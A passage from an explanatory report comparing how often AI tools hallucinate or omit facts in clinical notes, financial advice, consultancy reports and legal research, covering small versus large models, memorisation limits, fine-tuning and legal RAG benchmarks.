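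Some of the weaker models also calculated tax under outdated rules, which had changed in July 2024. In one test case, the old rules gave a tax bill of 23,516 rupees instead of the correct 26,145.

Missing warnings are harder to count than wrong figures. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* describes an audit of five AI platforms. The auditors considered the most consequential risk to be a collateral call, in which a lender demands more security because the assets backing a loan have lost value. This was among the risks the platforms were least likely to mention.

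Advice can also break suitability rules without containing a false sentence. Advisers have to consider a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to absorb losses, which depends on things like income, savings and how soon they will need the money. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models' recommendations depended almost entirely on willingness. If a client says she is comfortable with risk but needs her savings for a house next year, a portfolio of shares could be unsuitable even though it matches her stated preference.

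### Reports to government

In the best-known case involving a government report, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) it had charged for a review of an automated system for penalising welfare recipients, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. The review cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, drew attention to the errors. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI tool, and the government said the recommendations had not changed.

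A second case followed within weeks. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a Deloitte report for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers. According to Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, the report cost 1.6 million Canadian dollars, and internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the press investigation.

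*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that Western Australia wanted its money back for a Deloitte report on universities. The Deloitte report contained incorrect sums and fake references.

It can be hard to establish what role AI played in an error. In 2025, Australia's communications minister published a report on age-checking technology to support the country's social media ban for children under 16. Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) describes a Guardian analysis that found errors in six of the report's citations. Some of the identifiers led to different articles or to ones that don't exist. The British organisation behind the report first denied using AI, then said it had used AI to rework and shorten some paragraphs, but not to produce the citations.

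Like the court cases, these incidents don't give an error rate. They probably overrepresent fake references, because a report that left out an inconvenient study would be much less likely to make the news.

### Where omissions outnumber inventions

Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both studies of doctors' notes that relied on human reviewers, in the discharge drafts and in the answers about bruised lungs. *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* reports that omissions also made up most of the unintended changes when GPT-4 simplified clinical guidelines. In all of these tasks, the model must select from a larger body of information, so it has many chances to leave something out.

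Only 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues verified were omissions, compared with between 54% and 86% in earlier audits of AI-written notes. But Fox and colleagues instructed their reviewing models to reject doubtful findings, and it is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than to defend an invented one. The models accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. If they had accepted both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. Fox and colleagues also found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, which is similar to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found.

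*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a clearer exception. It tested a scribe that could see as well as hear while recording patients' medications. Out of 2,160 pieces of information, the scribe got 36 wrong and left out 10. Scribes that only listen omit much more in this task, so some omissions occur because the software can't see. The task may also matter. A form with a fixed list of fields makes it harder to leave something out, but each field is another place to enter the wrong drug or dose.

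The memo study doesn't help to settle the question, because it checked only the claims that the memos made.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The error rates for GPT-4's clinical notes (1.47%) and the investment memos (1.17% to 1.77%) are similar but not directly comparable. The clinical rate is the share of sentences with errors, and a sentence may contain several claims, while the memo rate is the share of individual claims. The clinical rate also includes anything the transcript did not support, while the memo rate includes only what the source contradicted. The table shows other differences.

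| Documents | What the rate counts | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 notes on simulated consultations | Sentences with a hallucination | Doctors with the transcript | 1.47% |
| Scribe notes at UC Davis | Notes with a hallucination | The treating doctor, from memory | 11.5% |
| Notes from three commercial scribes | Notes with any verified error | AI models told to reject doubtful findings | 31.3% |
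| Investment memos | Claims the source contradicts | Software with the source | 1.17–1.77% |
| Investment memos | Memos with at least one such claim | Software with the source | 37–41% |

The measured error rate can depend more on the judge's standard than on anything else. Fox and colleagues had the stricter of their two reviewing models reassess the same suspected errors in 115 of their notes, this time keeping any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Given the same suspected errors and the original strict instructions, the other company's model flagged 54.8% of the notes.

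Severity scales differ just as much. Reviewers called 44% of GPT-4's hallucinations major, and a grading system rated 77% of the commercial scribes' errors critical. The researchers had already filtered out most of the scribes' trivial errors, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the scribes made more dangerous mistakes. The 5.3% from UC Davis is a share of notes, not of errors, and is based on a third definition of serious harm.

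Whether the model had a source to work from also matters. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That figure counts whole answers to consumers' questions, so it can't show that chatbots are 30 or 40 times less accurate than systems writing memos from company filings. The systems also differ, since GPT-4 from 2023 is generations older than GPT-5.5, and a commercial scribe adds speech recognition, which can fail before a language model receives any text. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, models that summarised reports on stroke treatment had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, and the most common error was giving the wrong side for a blood vessel.

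Comparisons within a single study are safer, especially if the same reviewers assess both AI and human work. Fox and colleagues cite one such study by a scribe vendor, in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of notes that physicians wrote about the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, and a method that finds hallucinations in a fifth of doctors' notes may be too sensitive. But the 11-point gap is more informative than either percentage, because reviewers judged both sets of notes by the same method.

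## Are small models less reliable than large ones?

A small model knows fewer facts than a large one, so it makes more mistakes when it writes from memory. The gap narrows when the prompt contains the source text. Size predicts poorly whether a model will follow rules. The question matters to many organisations because the computers they own can run only a small model.

### Why organisations use small models

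The main reason is confidentiality, since anyone who uses a commercial model over the internet has to send the text to its provider. Wang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their consent-form system and suggest specialised models built on open-source ones as a possible solution.

Choosing a small model doesn't guarantee confidentiality. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the smaller models in their ranges, but customers can't download them. Confidential work needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. One of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need about 200 times as much memory as a model with 8 billion. Few hospitals or law firms have the hardware for that, so running a model locally usually means running a small one.

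Cost is another reason. Once an organisation has bought a suitable graphics card, each extra draft costs little more than the electricity. This suits a hospital that produces thousands of notes a day. An office that drafts a few contracts a month may find it cheaper to pay a provider for each use.

Organisations may also want to control which version of a model they use. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a model that a customer has already tested. New versions aren't always better, as GPT-5.1's citation errors showed. Even an open model can vary if somebody else runs it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a test of 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 produced output that differed statistically from the output of Meta's own version. However, a model that stays the same doesn't learn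 about later changes in the law.

### How much a model can store

A model that writes from memory has to store facts in its parameters. To measure how much information models can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers chose nearly all of these details at random, which let them calculate how many bits a model needed to store them. For example, a birthday chosen from 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits.

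Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. *How much can language models memorize?*, first released in 2025, used a different method and estimated 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 2 gigabytes. At the higher estimate, it could store 3.6 gigabytes. Harvard Law School Library's *Caselaw Access Project* contains over 6.7 million US court decisions, which fill about 40 million pages. Common Pile, a collection of training text, combines these with decisions from another archive, for a total of 6.9 million documents and 78 gigabytes of text. That is between 22 and 39 times what the model could store. Good compression software might reduce the text to 10 or 15 gigabytes, but that is still several times too much, and the model also has to store everything else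 it has learned.

A lawyer doesn't need a model to recite every opinion, however, and an 8-billion-parameter model could in principle hold a short index entry for every published American case. Sixteen billion bits divided among 6.9 million decisions is about 2,300 bits each, enough for the name, citation, court and date, and perhaps a sentence on the holding.

In practice, most cases don't appear often enough in the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was also useless, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would have about 58 bits per case, probably too few for the name alone. Many ordinary rulings must appear far fewer than 100 times. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*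 (2024), models could barely memorise facts in fewer than about 35 passes through the training data. Both experiments used artificial conditions, so the exact figures won't apply to commercial models. But the results suggest that too little repetition, as well as too little space, limits a small model's knowledge of obscure law.

Organisations often reduce a local model's memory needs through quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of capacity at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits capacity fell from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. Going from 8 bits to 4 would cut the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model from 8 gigabytes to 4, but a model already at capacity could lose about two thirds of its stored facts.

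### What small models remember in practice

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested recall on a task similar to legal citation. The researchers asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, without giving them any documents to consult. Software then searched for each reference in several databases. The table shows results for Meta's Llama models.

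| Parameters | References fully verified | References not verified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% |

The remaining references fell between these categories, and many were real papers with a wrong detail. The smallest models recalled hardly any references and filled in a template instead. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were the same 1971 book with different years. Qwen3 8B listed "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics.

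The researchers also fitted a formula to the results of 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + γ)

Here quality is a score from 0 to 1 for accurate and relevant references, P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, γ is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A tenfold increase in P adds 1.48 inside the brackets, and a tenfold increase in S adds 0.46. Making the model ten times larger therefore helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many published works on the topic. The two factors explain about 60% of the variation, so training methods and other differences also matter.

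Even very large models do badly on obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. By the formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Smith and colleagues recommend looking up such facts instead. A local court's filing rule is probably as obscure as the dropout topic.

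Newer small models don't seem to have closed this gap. Li put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 201 models and analysed the open-weight ones, whose sizes are public. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over older ones of the same size. Reasoning has improved much faster. Li cites an estimate that the size needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. A new small model may therefore reason as well as a much larger old one but still get the filing rule wrong.

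A model that lacks knowledge hallucinates only if it answers anyway. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B usually declined to answer, but some of the small open models in the Thai law test invented many of the sections they cited.

### When the source text is in the prompt

Size should matter less when the model can copy its facts from the prompt instead of remembering them. If the protocol is in the prompt, a model drafting the blood-pressure consent form can look up that there are eight visits. It has to find the right passage, copy it correctly and notice if something is missing, and developers have managed to fit skills of this kind into smaller models.

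Some facts still have to be worked out. If the protocol gives two weeks of screening, 48 weeks of treatment and two weeks of follow-up, the form should say that participation lasts 52 weeks, but the source may not state that total. Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o-mini had trouble calculating durations and similar values, and they recommend a more powerful model.

The clearest comparison of small and large models with access to sources is in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which tests systems that search a body of law and write an answer from the passages they find. The table shows its results beside those of three studies from earlier sections.

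| Study | What it measured | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Answers with at least one hallucinated claim | Llama 3.1 8B: 29.5–48.3% | GPT-5: 8.3–36.2% |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Unlawful interview questions, without a legal reminder | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.22% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 2.47% |
| Bücheler and colleagues | Consistency of privacy assessments (1 is best) | Qwen2.5 7B: 0.90–0.92; Llama 3.1 8B: 0.80–0.88; Ministral 8B: 0.48–0.78 | GPT-4o: 0.43–0.77; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.51–0.77 |
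| Wang and colleagues | Consent-form rules satisfied | GPT-4o-mini: near 100% in most cases | GPT-4o: near 100% in most cases |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so calling a model small or large relies partly on how the companies position their products. Li estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. The estimate for GPT-5 is about 2 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Haiku 4.5 answered 47% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on, answered 70%. This is consistent with Haiku being smaller, but a model that refuses to answer more often would also score lower.

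In the study by Das and colleagues, the ranges for the two models overlap because each model was tested with two search methods and two bodies of law, the GDPR and a national civil code. When both used the same search method on the same law, GPT-5 always did better, by 9 to 12 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and by 37.5 points in the other. It did so even though it made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

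This is good evidence that the small model was less reliable even with sources, but size may not be the only reason. GPT-5 is about a year newer than Llama 3.1 8B and comes from a different company. With one of the search methods, 36.2% of GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained a hallucination, compared with 21.5% for Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model that is probably much smaller. But Mixtral's answers were shorter, and the share of individual claims that were hallucinated was similar (4.7% for Mixtral and 5.6% for GPT-5).

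### Size and rule-following

Haiku's lead over Sonnet in the hiring experiment disappears when Nghiem and colleagues count only answers with exactly 25 questions. Haiku's unlawful share is then 0.71%, well above Sonnet's. Other pairs of models from the same company don't show a clear pattern either. Without a legal reminder, the larger model chose unlawful questions less often at OpenAI (0.58% for GPT-5.4 and 1.42% for GPT-5.4-mini) and at Mistral (1.20% for Large and 1.96% for Small). At Google, the smaller model did so less often (2.91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro).

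A model's generation seems to matter more than its size, as the responses to the memos showed. Newer small models also follow the format better. GPT-4o-mini returned exactly 25 questions in 49% of trials, while GPT-5.4-mini did so every time. An organisation that rejected small models because of a 2024 experiment would be relying on out-of-date evidence.

Some small models were also more sensitive to random sampling. When Nghiem and colleagues increased the randomness, the unlawful shares of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 9B rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in several conditions with little or no pressure. Most of the other models they discuss, including Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, barely changed. Anyone who runs a small model locally can control the randomness, and a low setting seems sensible for regulated text.

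In the privacy assessments, the two most consistent models were small, but the two most complete were the small Ministral and the large Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the battery-passport task, Bücheler and colleagues found that 97.5% of the files from Llama, a small model, were readable, compared with 76.2% of GPT-4o's and 75.0% of Sonnet's. But Sonnet passed the full technical check more often than Llama did (11.2% versus 5.0%).

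For the consent forms, the system's design mattered more than the choice of model. The specialised system satisfied nearly all the rules with either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. A simpler system using the same models satisfied about three quarters of the rules for the risks section.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

An organisation can adapt a small model to its own documents by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. For consent forms, the steps would be roughly as follows:

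1. Staff collect pairs of documents, each consisting of a protocol and the approved form based on it. They remove forms with known defects and set some pairs aside for testing.
2. The software gives the model a protocol and has it predict the approved form one token at a time.
3. Whenever the model gives the correct token too low a probability, the software slightly adjusts the parameters to raise it. To save memory, engineers often leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of added ones.
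4. After a few passes through the examples, staff test the model on the pairs they set aside.

Distillation uses a large model, called the teacher, to train a small one, called the student. In the simplest version, the teacher writes example documents, people or software discard the bad ones, and the student is fine-tuned on the rest. In another version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. If the teacher gives "months" a probability of 0.85 and "weeks" 0.12, the student learns both numbers, which carry more information than the correct word alone. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher runs on a provider's computers, the organisation has to use invented or anonymised documents to keep its real ones private.

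One objection is that fine-tuning can itself cause hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it already knew. Stopping the training early reduced these errors.

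Later findings suggest that the risk is real but depends on the training. Li cites a 2025 study in which models retained fewer facts after successive stages of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning evidently doesn't always erase rare knowledge. Smith and colleagues compared a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with a fine-tuned version called Hermes, and the papers Hermes correctly recalled were, if anything, more obscure, with a median of 589 citations compared with 806 for those the original recalled.

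The capacity experiments suggest that fine-tuning is safer for teaching format, tone, required sections and when to leave a field blank than for teaching facts. Models need to see a fact many times to store it, so a few passes through a set of examples teach facts poorly. If every example includes the protocol, the right answer is already in the prompt, so the training doesn't reward the model for stating things it doesn't know.

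The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that small models may especially need worked examples, because just reading about a clause helped the smaller model much less than the larger one. The two models differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence.

Fine-tuned models still need checking, as the errors in the stroke-treatment summaries showed. Even a few bad training examples can do great harm, as they did in the charter experiment. An organisation that trains a model on its old consent forms could teach it to repeat their omissions.

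## How much does looking up sources help?

Language models store rare facts poorly, so developers often have software look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model writes an answer from them. This reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. In the tests of legal RAG systems described below, about 4% to 48% of answers contained a hallucination, depending on the system and the questions.

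### From question to answer

A benchmark by Das and colleagues includes the question of how old a child must be to give valid consent to the processing of personal data under the GDPR. Article 8 sets the age at 16 for online services offered directly to children, but each EU country can set a lower age, down to 13. A RAG system finds and writes this answer in several steps, any of which can go wrong.

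The software first splits the documents into passages. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used passages of 600 tokens that overlap by 120, because the articles in its legal texts vary greatly in length. The overlap helps because a cut can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ended with the age of 16 and the next contained the exception, a system that fetched only the first would give an incomplete answer.

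Next, the software builds an index of the passages. For a keyword search, the index lists which passages contain each word. For a search by meaning, a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

When a question arrives, the software scores the passages against it. BM25, a standard keyword method, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With common settings, a word that occurs twice in a passage of average length adds 1.375 times as many points as a word that occurs once, and further repetition can't raise that multiple above 2.2. An embedding search turns the question into numbers too, and finds the passages whose numbers are most similar.

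BM25 should find Article 8 if the question contains the words "child" and "consent". But a parent might ask when a thirteen-year-old can sign up for an app, a question that shares few words with the article. An embedding search can match that question to the article, although it may rank a passage about consent in general higher.

The software then puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, along with the question. Das and colleagues used ten passages, or about 6,000 tokens, because one of their models could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time. If Article 8 ranked eleventh, the model would not receive it and might rely on its training instead.

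Finally, the model writes the answer, with citations if the system provides them. It still works by predicting tokens, so it can misstate a correct passage, for example by giving the age as 16 throughout the EU.

A passage can also match the question without being the law that applies. Article 8 doesn't list the age each country has chosen, so the collection has to include the relevant country's law, and the search has to rank it above similar laws from other countries. If the country has since changed the age, the old version may match the question just as well as the new one.

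### The first test of commercial tools

*Hallucination-Free?* was the first systematic test of commercial legal tools that use RAG. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before running the tests, so they couldn't pick questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

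The researchers put the questions to three products that spring. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides and articles by lawyers at Thomson Reuters, which owns both it and Westlaw. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citations for its main points. The researchers graded every answer by hand, and another grader agreed with 85.4% of the grades in a sample of 48. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

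| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | just over 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, but it also answered more of the questions. Direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Practical Law were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so some of the apparent benefit of these two products came from answering less often. Lexis+ AI still did better than the other two products when only direct answers were counted.

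The researchers suggest that Westlaw's tool hallucinated more than Lexis+ AI partly because it wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21% of its direct answers and Westlaw's tool in 44%. By the compounding formula, Lexis+ AI's rate would have been roughly 31% if its answers had been as long as Westlaw's, assuming that errors were independent and its error rate per word stayed the same. Length therefore probably explains less than half of the difference.

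### What went wrong

The products show which documents they fetched, so the researchers could often work out why an answer was wrong. The table gives the share of each product's hallucinated answers that involved each cause. Some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
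| The model reasoned badly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor searches often returned sources that had similar wording to the question but weren't relevant to it. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, probably because the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. In another answer, Lexis+ AI explained the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, using a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept.

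Some sources were inapplicable because courts had since rejected the law in them. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as still valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned that rule.

Westlaw's tool more often found the right text but misread it. In one answer, it said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner. It also gave the opposite of the holding in several cases, including one from the US Supreme Court.

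The researchers also noticed something more troubling: Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the error stays in the text, but the reader loses the citation that could have exposed it.

### The vendors' objections

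The first version of the study, from May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Practical Law and did not cover Westlaw's tool. Critics objected that Practical Law isn't meant for general legal research. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the researchers had asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to the Westlaw tool, without success. The company granted access after the study came out, and the researchers found that the tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Practical Law.

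Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied in a post that the company's own tests, which used real customers' questions and had at least two lawyers grade each answer, showed about 90% accuracy. Dahn suggested that the study may have found more errors because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. The company also tells customers to use the tool to speed up their research, not to replace it.

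LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had used a wider definition. It also pointed out that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the tests. The argument about definitions continued that August. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed replacing "hallucination" with "error" because people often use "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication.

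The researchers responded that they didn't intend their figures as estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. They chose difficult questions because those are the ones lawyers most need to research, and only the vendors know what customers ask. They also found high hallucination rates on general research questions, such as those used to prepare for the bar exam, so unusual questions can't explain the whole result.

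The study is strong evidence against the claim that RAG had eliminated hallucinations, but a law firm can't use its 17% or 33% figures to predict errors in the firm's own work. No one outside Thomson Reuters can check the 90% figure, because the company did not publish its test data. Even if that figure is right, up to one answer in ten would be inaccurate.

Both companies have since replaced or upgraded their products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) dates Lexis's Protégé to January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel to August 2025, and advises caution in applying the study's results to them. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) announces a Canadian Westlaw product with "agentic" research, in which the AI plans and carries out several steps instead of running a single search. These changes may well have reduced errors, although the false quotations in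 *Farris* came from a brief a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel.

### Newer independent tests

*VLAIR* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI, compared three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who used no generative AI. It used 200 questions, most of them from large law firms, and collected the AI answers in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

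The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the lawyers averaged 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). These scores include partial credit, so they can't be converted into hallucination rates. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost marks for being brief.

ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the comparison was between two kinds of lookup. The specialist tools averaged 76% for the quality of their sources, and ChatGPT averaged 70%. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web, while legal tools often search only their own databases.

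The test made retrieval easier by indicating which jurisdiction to search for each question. This removed one of the main causes of error reported in *Hallucination-Free?*. Most participants still did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, which probably skews the published results towards good ones. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew. LexisNexis had withdrawn from an earlier Vals AI study, telling Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

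A test of newer Westlaw and Lexis features was much less favourable. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that compare the laws of all 50 US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. The correct answers came from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers spend more than six months compiling.

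| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were correct | Share of true "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier test | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, frequently because it had found a law on a related topic. Lexis+ AI instead missed most of the laws it should have found. It also gave different answers to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it, which may have lowered its score.

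STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped develop, preserves the structure of the legal code and attaches definitions and cross-referenced provisions to each section. A language model then judges the relevance of every section that passes an initial keyword filter. This takes about 3.3 hours per question for all 50 states. The result suggests that much of the error in ordinary RAG comes from how systems prepare and search the law, and that better engineering can reduce it.

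STARA still made retrieval errors. The keyword filter excluded laws with unusual wording, and the system couldn't find rules that exist only in regulations because it searched only statutes. It also sometimes relied on expired rules. For example, Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000, and STARA presented it as the state's current method.

The survey was also unreliable. Of the 181 "yes" answers that STARA gave and the Department of Labor's lawyers had not, 135 were correct. The researchers rechecked only some of the commercial tools' answers this way, so those tools' scores may be slightly too low. But in a sample of 47 such answers from Westlaw's tool, only five were correct.

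### How errors are spread across answers

Das and colleagues counted individual claims, which neither of the tests above did. They tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. Their 317 questions cover the GDPR in English (149) and Luxembourg's civil code in French (168). The answers have to come from specific provisions, so a language model can't easily use its general knowledge of famous cases.

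| Search and model | GDPR claims hallucinated | GDPR answers affected | Civil code claims hallucinated | Civil code answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
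| Embeddings, Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Embeddings, GPT-4o | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Embeddings, GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

Neither BM25 nor embedding search was consistently better. GPT-5 hallucinated less with BM25, while GPT-4o hallucinated in fewer answers with embeddings. An organisation therefore needs to test the combination of model and search method it plans to use.

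These rates leave out claims copied faithfully from irrelevant passages, because Das and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any fetched passage supported it. BM25 fetched many irrelevant passages on the civil code, where only about 28% of its passages contained anything from the reference answer, compared with about 76% on the GDPR. As a result, 13.7% of Llama's claims and 14.5% of Mixtral's were absent from the reference answer and came from irrelevant passages. Some may have been true, but many probably didn't answer the question.

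Das and colleagues also tried to separate unsupported claims from contradicted ones. When GPT-5 used embeddings on the GDPR, 5.6% of its claims were hallucinated and 1.5% were contradicted, so the researchers concluded that most of the hallucinations were merely unsupported. But when it used BM25 on the civil code, 1.2% were hallucinated and 6.1% were contradicted, which would be impossible if contradicted claims were a subset of hallucinated ones. The two measures presumably compare claims with different texts, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of unsupported claims. The researchers also found that their checking software was especially poor at detecting contradictions.

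The results are a good test of the compounding formula. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest claim-level hallucination rate on the GDPR (1.5%) and made an average of 17.9 claims per answer. If errors were independent, about 24% of its answers (1 − 0.985^17.9) would contain a hallucination. The observed figure was 20.1%, which suggests that errors cluster slightly in the same answers.

The clustering is probably stronger than this. The 1.5% is an average of each answer's rate, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. The 149 answers contained 51 hallucinated claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 43 answers would contain a hallucination, but only 30 did, and half of those contained more than one. Finding one error in an answer is therefore a good reason to check the rest of it closely.

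For Llama with BM25 on the civil code, the same calculation predicts hallucinations in 63% of answers, but the observed rate was 45.8%. Failed searches could explain this stronger clustering, since a search that misses the right article leaves every claim in the answer unsupported.

### False premises and the person asking

RAG does not reliably protect against false premises. One benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR contains no such requirement. A search returns the best-matching passages whether or not they answer the question, so the model receives ten passages about assessments, safeguards and transparency. It then has to infer from the requirement's absence in those passages that it doesn't exist.

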